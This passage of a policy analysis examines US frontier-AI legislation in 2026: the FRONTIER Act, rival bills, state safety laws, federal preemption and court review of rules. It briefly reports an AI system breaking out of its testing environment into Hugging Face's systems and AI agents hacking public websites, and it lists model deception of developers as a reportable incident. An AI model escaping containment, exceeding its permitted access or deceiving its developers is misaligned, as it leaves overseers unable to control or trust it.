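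Slow coalition building can also give lawmakers time to respond to new developments. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament and the Council were still working on their positions, and the final act has a chapter on such models. If the EU had finished in eighteen months, it would have had to amend its new law almost at once. The timing was partly luck, since a breakthrough a year later would have come too late for the negotiations.

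### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill on frontier AI began as a discussion draft, a text that members of Congress publish to get reactions before they introduce a bill. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released it on June 4, 2026, as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations.

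The draft also had long sections on education, jobs, fraud, cybersecurity and research. One provision would have created up to eight AI centres at community colleges and technical schools. Adding such provisions is a common way to build a coalition, because a member with little interest in AI safety may want a new centre in their district. Buchanan and Tullock called this vote trading logrolling. It can help a minority with strong preferences get something it badly needs, but it can also fill a law with projects that few people would have supported separately.

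The first reactions to the draft were mixed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week, and described the party as divided between compromise and sweeping regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, strongly opposed the draft because of its effect on state laws.

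The sponsors had anticipated some of the doubts. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, explains that state attorneys general would share the power to enforce the rules, so federal inaction could not leave them unenforced. It also argues that private auditors could adapt faster than a federal regulator.

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said in the announcement from Representative Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. The AI system was OpenAI's, and it had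 got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident drew more attention to the bill, but it cannot explain most of the text, which the sponsors had been revising since June.

The bill covers any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same threshold the Commerce Department used in its abandoned 2024 proposal. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Companies would also have to report some events that harmed nobody, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Representative Trahan's office, allows a comparison with the draft.

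| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan and undergo audits | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Who must have auditors judge whether the plan is adequate | The same companies | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending |
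| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who is in charge | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year | A new under secretary of commerce, with no funding in the bill |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Reinstatement and double back pay | None |
| Government power to halt a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |

Several changes closed gaps in the draft, which would have let a company with modest revenue spend billions on frontier models without publishing a safety plan. The new spending test covers many such companies, and the definition in *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, counts the money however the company's accountants classify it. But the revenue test still applies, so a company with no revenue would apparently escape the heavier duties, whatever it spent.

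The sponsors also narrowed the bill's effect on state law, although they dropped the draft's three-year limit on that effect. According to Representative Trahan's office, the narrower version won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. The seven weeks of feedback therefore served much of the purpose of a comment period before anyone had to vote.

The losses were also serious. Only the June draft protected employees who report a danger, which can end a career. The loss of the $100 million matters because the government needs staff to read the reports and license the auditors. The draft would have given that work to an existing centre and raised its budget from $15 million. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the July bill creates the new under secretary's office in a single line among the definitions. The sponsors may have cut these parts partly to keep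 the bill away from other committees, since Trahan's office described it as a revision of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions".

Two other provisions would run into problems common in rulemaking. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on three subjects, including the minimum contents of a safety plan, and two full White House reviews could take up all of that time. Auditors of the largest companies would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which means estimating the same unknown probabilities that make cost-benefit analysis of AI rules difficult.

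Many safety researchers and policy groups praised the resulting bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable reactions from various people published by Representative Trahan's office. He also expected it to be hard to pass.

Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. That month Broadband Breakfast, a technology policy news outlet, reported that 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925*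 (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House had also referred it to the Science Committee.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The bill had not become law by early December, and supporters will have to introduce it again after this Congress ends in early January 2027. The sponsors needed only seven weeks to turn a draft into a better bill, but more than four months later the House had still not passed it.

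### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act also competes with other proposals, and their supporters disagree on substance. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems. In September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from different parties, would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate.

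Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has proposed that frontier developers write protocols for catastrophic risk and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to a summary from her office. The FRONTIER Act sends its reports to the Commerce Department instead. The choice of department affects which committees can claim jurisdiction over a bill, and so who gets a chance to block it.

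The Senate talks with the most powerful participants had produced no public text by mid-September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care, which would oblige developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), summarising Reuters' reporting on the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, an example of how a committee chair can stop a bill by scheduling other business.

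Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). Such a bill can help a moderate one by making it look like a reasonable compromise, but it can also hurt the moderate bill if members who favour a ban refuse to vote for anything less.

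Anthropic, which any of these laws would cover, wrote its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). For example, Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

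Companies often draft bills, and a developer may well know which requirements are workable, so the secrecy is a larger problem than the drafting itself. A private draft can influence what members consider reasonable before opponents know it exists and before the bill reaches its first veto point. In this case, publication brought criticism and a promised correction within days, much as Trahan and Obernolte's public draft had brought useful changes over seven weeks. Congress could require companies to disclose any legislative text they give to members, and this would not delay legislation.

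### After the midterms

Public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI in September led to several new bipartisan efforts in Congress within a week, but no law. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach while the president opposed regulation.

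The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in exit polls that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures ("What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", November 2026).

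Democrats will now choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, so they will control two of the veto points that stopped AI bills in 2026. But they will probably hold no more than 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). With 56, they would still need four Republican votes to end debate. If the president vetoed a bill, overriding him would take eleven Republican senators, assuming every senator voted, as well as two-thirds of the House.

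Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were also debating how to organise their work on AI. Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly", suggested a select committee on AI to complement the existing committees. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, proposed a joint committee of both parties and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, reported that he also wanted existing committees to supervise the industry more closely.

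A new committee could give members the technical staff they lack and settle disputes between the older committees before those disputes delay a bill. But if every AI bill also needed its approval, the committee would become another veto point. It would help most if it could investigate issues and draft bills but had no power to block them.

Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at an AI policy organisation, worry more about secrecy. They think Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by organising off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Politicians can offer concessions more easily in private, but it is harder for outsiders to notice a bad one. A sensible compromise would be to negotiate in private and then publish the full text some weeks before a vote.

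By December Democrats were arguing that the rapid growth of AI demanded action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). Their most practical route may be to attach AI provisions to a bill that Congress feels it must pass. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI research, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. Congress could pass a short requirement to report serious incidents the same way. But members vote on a defence bill of a thousand pages or more as a whole, and very few will have read the part about AI.

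## State laws and federal preemption

While the federal bills waited for a vote, states passed AI laws of their own. California, New York and Illinois have each adopted one for frontier developers. State legislators introduced 1,134 bills on all aspects of AI in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress could override, or preempt, any of these laws because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. It could set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules, or it could bar stricter rules, which would prevent states from making up for a federal standard that is too weak.

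### What dividing power is for

The best-known defence of state lawmaking is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court had struck down an Oklahoma law that required ice companies to hold a licence, which the state could refuse if existing companies already met local demand. Brandeis argued that a state may serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can then copy the policies that work.

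Oklahoma's law, which also protected established ice sellers from newcomers, is a reminder that industries can capture states too. But capturing every state and the federal government at once is difficult, which gives the public some insurance. By the early 2000s several states had restricted predatory mortgages, whose terms trap borrowers. In 2004, a few years before the mortgage crash, the federal regulator that oversees national banks and is funded by their fees exempted them from these state laws. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks then made more loans with prepayment penalties in the states whose laws no longer bound them, compared with national banks elsewhere. Competing lenders responded with riskier mortgages of their own.

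Brandeis's promise that experiments stay local is less true of AI. A model released in Texas is available in Ohio the same day, so a state that decides not to regulate puts other states at risk. Strict rules also spread if the state is large enough, as California's furniture flammability standard did. California adopted the standard in 1975 and took 38 years to replace its open-flame test with one that manufacturers could pass without flame retardants. Congress made the new version the national standard in December 2020.

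The more ordinary problem with having many lawmakers is paperwork. A company that sells nationally has to track every state's bills, file similar reports in different formats and pay lawyers to find the differences. If one state gives developers 15 days to report an incident and another gives them 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Conflicting laws are worse. If one state required models to refuse a certain request and another forbade the refusal, no single model could comply with both.

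### Whether states learn from one another

State policy experiments are useful only if someone studies the results. There may also be too few of them, because, as Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), politicians have reason to let other states take the risk of experimenting first.

States sometimes learn from each other's experiments. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) examined the children's health insurance programmes that states set up from the late 1990s. States were more likely to copy a programme that had raised the share of poor children with insurance. They were also more likely to copy states that resembled them politically and demographically.

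Other evidence is less encouraging. In survey experiments with city officials, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) found that officials who disliked a policy on ideological grounds were less willing to learn about other cities' experience with it, although evidence that the policy had worked made them less reluctant. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), DellaVigna and Kim studied more than 700 state policies and found that neighbouring states' policies best predicted what a state would adopt in the second half of the twentieth century, but that since 2000 the policies of politically aligned states have been the best predictor. Some legislators also copy text from interest groups. A 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years,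 more than 2,100 of which became law.

Learning seems to work best when success is easy to measure, as with the number of insured children. Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a state law prevented. But after a law has been in force for a while, states can find out whether companies file useful reports, how much the reports cost and whether officials read them.

### California's two attempts

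California's SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious attempt to regulate frontier developers in the United States. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, build in the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities.

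Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, treated transparency as the basis for other safety work and proposed that independent experts test models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

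Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto and took effect on January 1, 2026. Center Forward (2026), a policy group, lists the law's main duties as publishing risk assessments and safety disclosures, reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk. The usual deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

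SB 53 kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it did little to address the objection Newsom gave for his veto. Instead, it reduced the burden on developers by dropping the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. As CSIS recounts, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, although the governor's experts had recommended such evaluations. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

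The law's first months showed that a developer can comply by publishing a document that addresses every requirement but reveals very little (Bullock, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock gave the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only in cursory and general terms. He saw no realistic way for California to demand more.

### New York and Illinois

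New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. An early version required outside audits, but opponents got that requirement removed. The final version follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some rules. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

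Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in the spring of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the bill combines New York's deadline and penalties with whistleblower protection like California's. It also restores the outside audits that the other two states had dropped.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
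|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Bullock thinks the Illinois audits may achieve little. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the law gives no agency explicit power to define either. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit, he thinks, will discourage companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. He does not blame the drafters, because in his view Illinois lacks the expertise to run a complicated technical programme for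 companies based in other states.

CSIS describes the states as laboratories and concludes that the heaviest approaches failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That is a fair account of what legislators learned about politics, but it is much less informative about safety, because the states copied one another before there were any results to learn from. Hochul signed New York's law before California's SB 53 had taken effect, and Illinois legislators voted when SB 53 had been in force for about five months. The shutdown duty was dropped because it was unpopular, not because a state had tried it and found that it didn't work.

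Congress has had slightly more information to work with. The June federal draft used California's 15-day deadline, and the July bill changed it to the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws. Both federal texts would also let officials set minimum standards for safety frameworks, a power California lacks when a company publishes an empty framework.

### Colorado's unfinished experiment

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its drafters had worked from a Connecticut bill that failed the same month. The act would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users would also have had to assess each system's effects and let people appeal. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect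 in February 2026.

They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they postponed the start to June 30, 2026. In May 2026, weeks before that date, Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By then xAI and the federal Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled.

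The postponement spared businesses from preparing for duties that Colorado later dropped. It also means that, after two years of argument, nobody has evidence on whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination. Companies that opposed the act benefited from the delay nearly as much as they would have from repeal. Opponents of AI safety laws can use the same tactic whenever legislators leave a long gap between passing a law and enforcing it.

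### Overriding states without Congress

The federal government first tried to stop state AI laws through the 2025 budget bill. House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restrict AI, but proposed almost nothing to replace them. A compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

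President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in a federal broadband programme after networks are built. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes how the White House has also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

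A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Two Supreme Court cases about pigs show how much the outcome depends on whether Congress has acted. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because Congress had expressly barred states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states, because no federal statute conflicted with the ban. As long as Congress has passed no law on frontier developers, SB 53 looks more like the second case.

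In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took another approach, asking for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

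Lawsuits and funding threats can influence legislators even without a court ruling, since defending a law costs money and few governors want to lose a broadband grant. They may have influenced Colorado's legislators, who had nevertheless already postponed their act four months before the executive order. Despite the order, Illinois passed SB 315 and Connecticut passed a broad AI law, which Governor Ned Lamont signed although the industry had asked him to veto it.

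### Four versions of preemption in Congress

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. The bills that followed became steadily narrower.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Could a state have a stricter law on frontier safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025, for ten years | Most laws restricting AI models and systems | No |
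| Discussion draft, June 2026, for three years | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, with no end date | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic-risk policy | Not in those areas |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, summary of November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Yes |

The June draft exempted general laws, such as those on fraud, and laws about what happens after a model's release. Roll Call quoted a document from Trahan's office that described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. Among the laws the draft would displace, the document also listed a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

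Bullock expected courts to go much further. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Following *Harris*, a court would probably consider what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that discusses sex with them. On paper this law regulates the product, but if a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, the federal law could displace the state's. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new act and Texas rules against building systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He considered the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought passing it as written would do more harm than good.

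The FRONTIER Act addresses most of this criticism. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. This is close to the exchange Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which states give up only the kinds of rules that the federal law replaces. The word "new" is still unclear. Read literally, it might spare duties California already enforces, but the summary from Representative Trahan's office names the state's SB 53 as a target.

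The November 19 summary goes further and proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. In a simple case, such as a shorter deadline, it is easy to see which law is stricter. But the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft counted some incidents that had harmed nobody, which the state laws did not, and left out cases in which a model deceives its developer, which the state laws included. Neither definition is more protective than the other. If a court compared whole statutes, a state could lose its entire law because of one weak clause. It would be safer to compare the laws duty by duty and keep the state's version when in doubt, and Congress should write that rule into the bill.

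### One national standard or a floor

Supporters of a single standard argue that AI risks are national. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made this case for their draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, writing that such risks "don't stop at state lines". There is also a democratic argument that if developers build one model for the whole country, California's legislature in effect makes policy for Ohioans, who cannot vote it out.

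The federal government also has far more expertise than any state. Bullock stressed that a federal department can write detailed rules, license auditors and revoke their licences, and that only the federal government can realistically run a complex national security project. He wanted it to start building that capacity at once, because it cannot hire and train the necessary staff during an emergency.

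The industry's case for preemption is mainly about cost. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of three similar safety laws that apply to a handful of very large companies.

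OpenAI supports a national standard based on the state laws. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states work out a common framework and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. Congress would also preempt the states. The plan would therefore preserve what the states had learned by 2026 but stop them from learning more about the same risks.

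Those who want a floor expect the first federal law to become outdated. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's floor into a ceiling while the technology was still moving fast. His group accepts narrow preemption but wants it to be conditional. Bullock was less worried about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when more capable models may have made stronger rules politically possible. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass such laws, but with a ceiling, every update would have to get through Congress and all its veto points.

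A federal floor seems better than a ceiling for the duties now under discussion. The arguments about national risks and federal expertise support having a federal law, and a floor is one. Only the arguments about uniformity and about California governing Ohio support a ceiling, and they are weak against a duty to publish or report, because a developer can meet the strictest version without changing its model for anyone else.

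They are much stronger against rules that change the model itself. If one state required a licence before release, developers would either delay the model for the whole country or withhold it from that state. If every state required one, they could make fifty different decisions. The rules for car emissions offer a compromise, in which Congress limits the number of rulebooks without limiting it to one. Since 1967 Congress has let California, with federal permission, set stricter standards than the national ones, and since 1977 other states have been free to choose California's version. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. The arrangement is not secure, because in June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions.

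### The gap between state and federal law

Even a well-designed ceiling could leave the country less protected for a time. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) called this a problem of sequence in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed commentary on OpenAI's proposal. Preemption needs only a sentence in a statute and can take effect the day the president signs it. The federal system meant to replace state law needs test methods, definitions and qualified auditors, many of which do not exist yet. If Congress preempts the state laws first, companies may operate for years under neither state nor federal rules.

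Khan's example was a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents they must report. SB 53, by contrast, is already in force with its own definitions and penalties.

The size of the gap would depend on the duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, the obligation to report an incident comes from the statute itself, so it could begin quickly if the new office had staff to receive the reports. Auditor licensing and the minimum contents of a safety framework have to wait for rules. The bill allows 180 days for these, but an average economically significant rule takes 2.4 years. If Congress had passed the June draft and its rules had taken that long, they would have been unfinished for all but about the last seven months of the three-year ban on state laws.

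A federal floor reduces this danger but does not remove it. A stronger federal duty would preempt a state duty that is weaker as written, even if the state enforces its duty and nobody yet enforces the federal one. Courts could create a similar gap by striking down the federal duties but leaving the preemption clause in place.

Congress could prevent both problems by adding a few sentences that let each state duty lapse only once the matching federal duty is in force and a federal office is ready to administer it. The state duty would revive if a court blocked the federal version. Developers might have to comply with two similar laws for a year or two, but the extra cost would be small because most of them already write the documents that SB 53 requires. The overlap would also give them a good reason to want the federal rules finished on time.

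## Review by the courts

Courts can still strike down a federal rule that has gotten through Congress, public comment and White House review. Judicial review is meant to keep agencies within the powers Congress gave them and to make them give real reasons for their decisions.

### Bringing a challenge

Anyone who sues over a rule needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the rule causes and a court can remedy. A company that has to obey the rule nearly always qualifies, and states and public interest groups often do too. Judges opened the courts to groups other than regulated companies in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

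Some statutes send challenges to agency rules straight to a federal appeals court and allow only 60 days to file. Otherwise the challenger usually starts in a district court and has six years. In *Corner Post* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule injures the challenger, not when the agency publishes it. A company founded in 2035 could therefore sue over a rule from 2027. New AI developers appear every year, so an AI rule under the six-year limit might never be safe from challenge. Congress can prevent this by writing a short filing period into the statute.

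A rule normally stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. If the challenger wins, the court usually cancels the rule, but it may instead strike down only the unlawful part or leave the rule in force while the agency fixes it. Replacing a cancelled rule may take another round of notice and comment.

### The hard look

Judges check whether an agency followed the required procedure and stayed within its statute. They also examine its reasoning, a practice called hard look review. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts in future models. It repealed the order in 1981, under President Reagan, because carmakers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, holding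 that the department should at least have considered requiring airbags instead.

Under the test in *State Farm*, a decision is unlawful if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It is also unlawful if it is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. Judges are not supposed to ask whether they would have chosen the same policy. The test protects companies from careless rules, but the airbag case shows that it also prevents agencies from carelessly repealing safety rules.

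Courts cancel many rules because agencies explained or documented them inadequately. This accounted for nearly 40 percent of cancelled rules, according to a 1997 article that Wagner cites. It can also be hard to predict how much explanation a court will require. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, discusses *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), which concerned limits on nitrogen oxide pollution in 23 states. After courts had suspended the limits for twelve of the states, the rest argued that the EPA had not explained why its plan still made economic sense for so few states. The Supreme Court agreed, although four justices thought the agency had explained enough.

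In an earlier case about airbags, in 1972, a federal appeals court suspended a version of the requirement because the government had not described its crash-test dummy precisely enough, so two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. Tests of AI models are much less standardised than crash tests, so a rule that required models to get a certain test score before release would invite the same objection. A rule that required developers to run tests and report the results would be easier to defend.

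Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats like this one led the car safety agency to write fewer new standards and rely more on recalls, which courts upheld more readily. If they are right, court review pushed the agency towards correcting defects after cars were on the road. That is a poor substitute for prevention with products that can't be recalled, such as published model weights.

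### Old statutes and new technology

Two recent doctrines make it riskier for an agency to regulate AI under a law that Congress wrote for something else. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still find the agency's reading persuasive, and Congress may still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term or fill in details.

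In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said that under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress if it claims to have found in an old statute an "unheralded power" that would transform its authority. Scholars disagree about how much either decision changes. Revesz quotes some who think the decisions cripple government and others who point to ambiguities and limits in the opinions.

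The risk that a court will strike down an AI rule depends on what the rule demands. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the department had used for decades to survey industries important to defence. The department could have argued that it was applying a familiar power to a new industry. Its opponents could have replied that regular reports on unfinished models go well beyond a survey. A rule under the same act that required a government licence to train a model would almost certainly fail in court. The Federal Trade Commission has a stronger legal position when it sues a developer for lying about safety, because it has punished deceptive business claims since the 1930s.

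*Loper Bright* also limits officials who want less regulation. A court would not have to defer to the FTC's theory that it can preempt state AI laws.

Congress can avoid most of these problems by passing a statute that states plainly which duties an agency may impose and which definitions it may change. Without one, an agency could spend two years on a rule and then learn that it never had the power to issue it.

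### What litigation does to rules

Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, later traced what happened in court to the ninety EPA rules on toxic air pollution from her earlier study of comments. Judges reviewed only about seven of them, or 8 percent. Public interest groups won nearly all of their cases, often because the EPA had violated basic terms of the Clean Air Act. But these victories had little practical effect. For most of the rules that courts cancelled, the agency ignored the ruling or read it narrowly, and had not issued a replacement.

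Far more rules never reached a judge, and they may matter more than those that did. Wagner, like Bagley, suspects that the threat of a lawsuit gives industry leverage over these rules, so judicial review may strengthen the companies it was supposed to check. It is uncertain how often that threat changed a rule.

Johnson found that opponents challenged 75 percent of the EPA's economically significant rules, which is consistent with Wagner's 8 percent. Johnson counted lawsuits against the most expensive rules, while Wagner counted judgments on all the rules of one type. Many lawsuits end in a settlement rather than a judgment.

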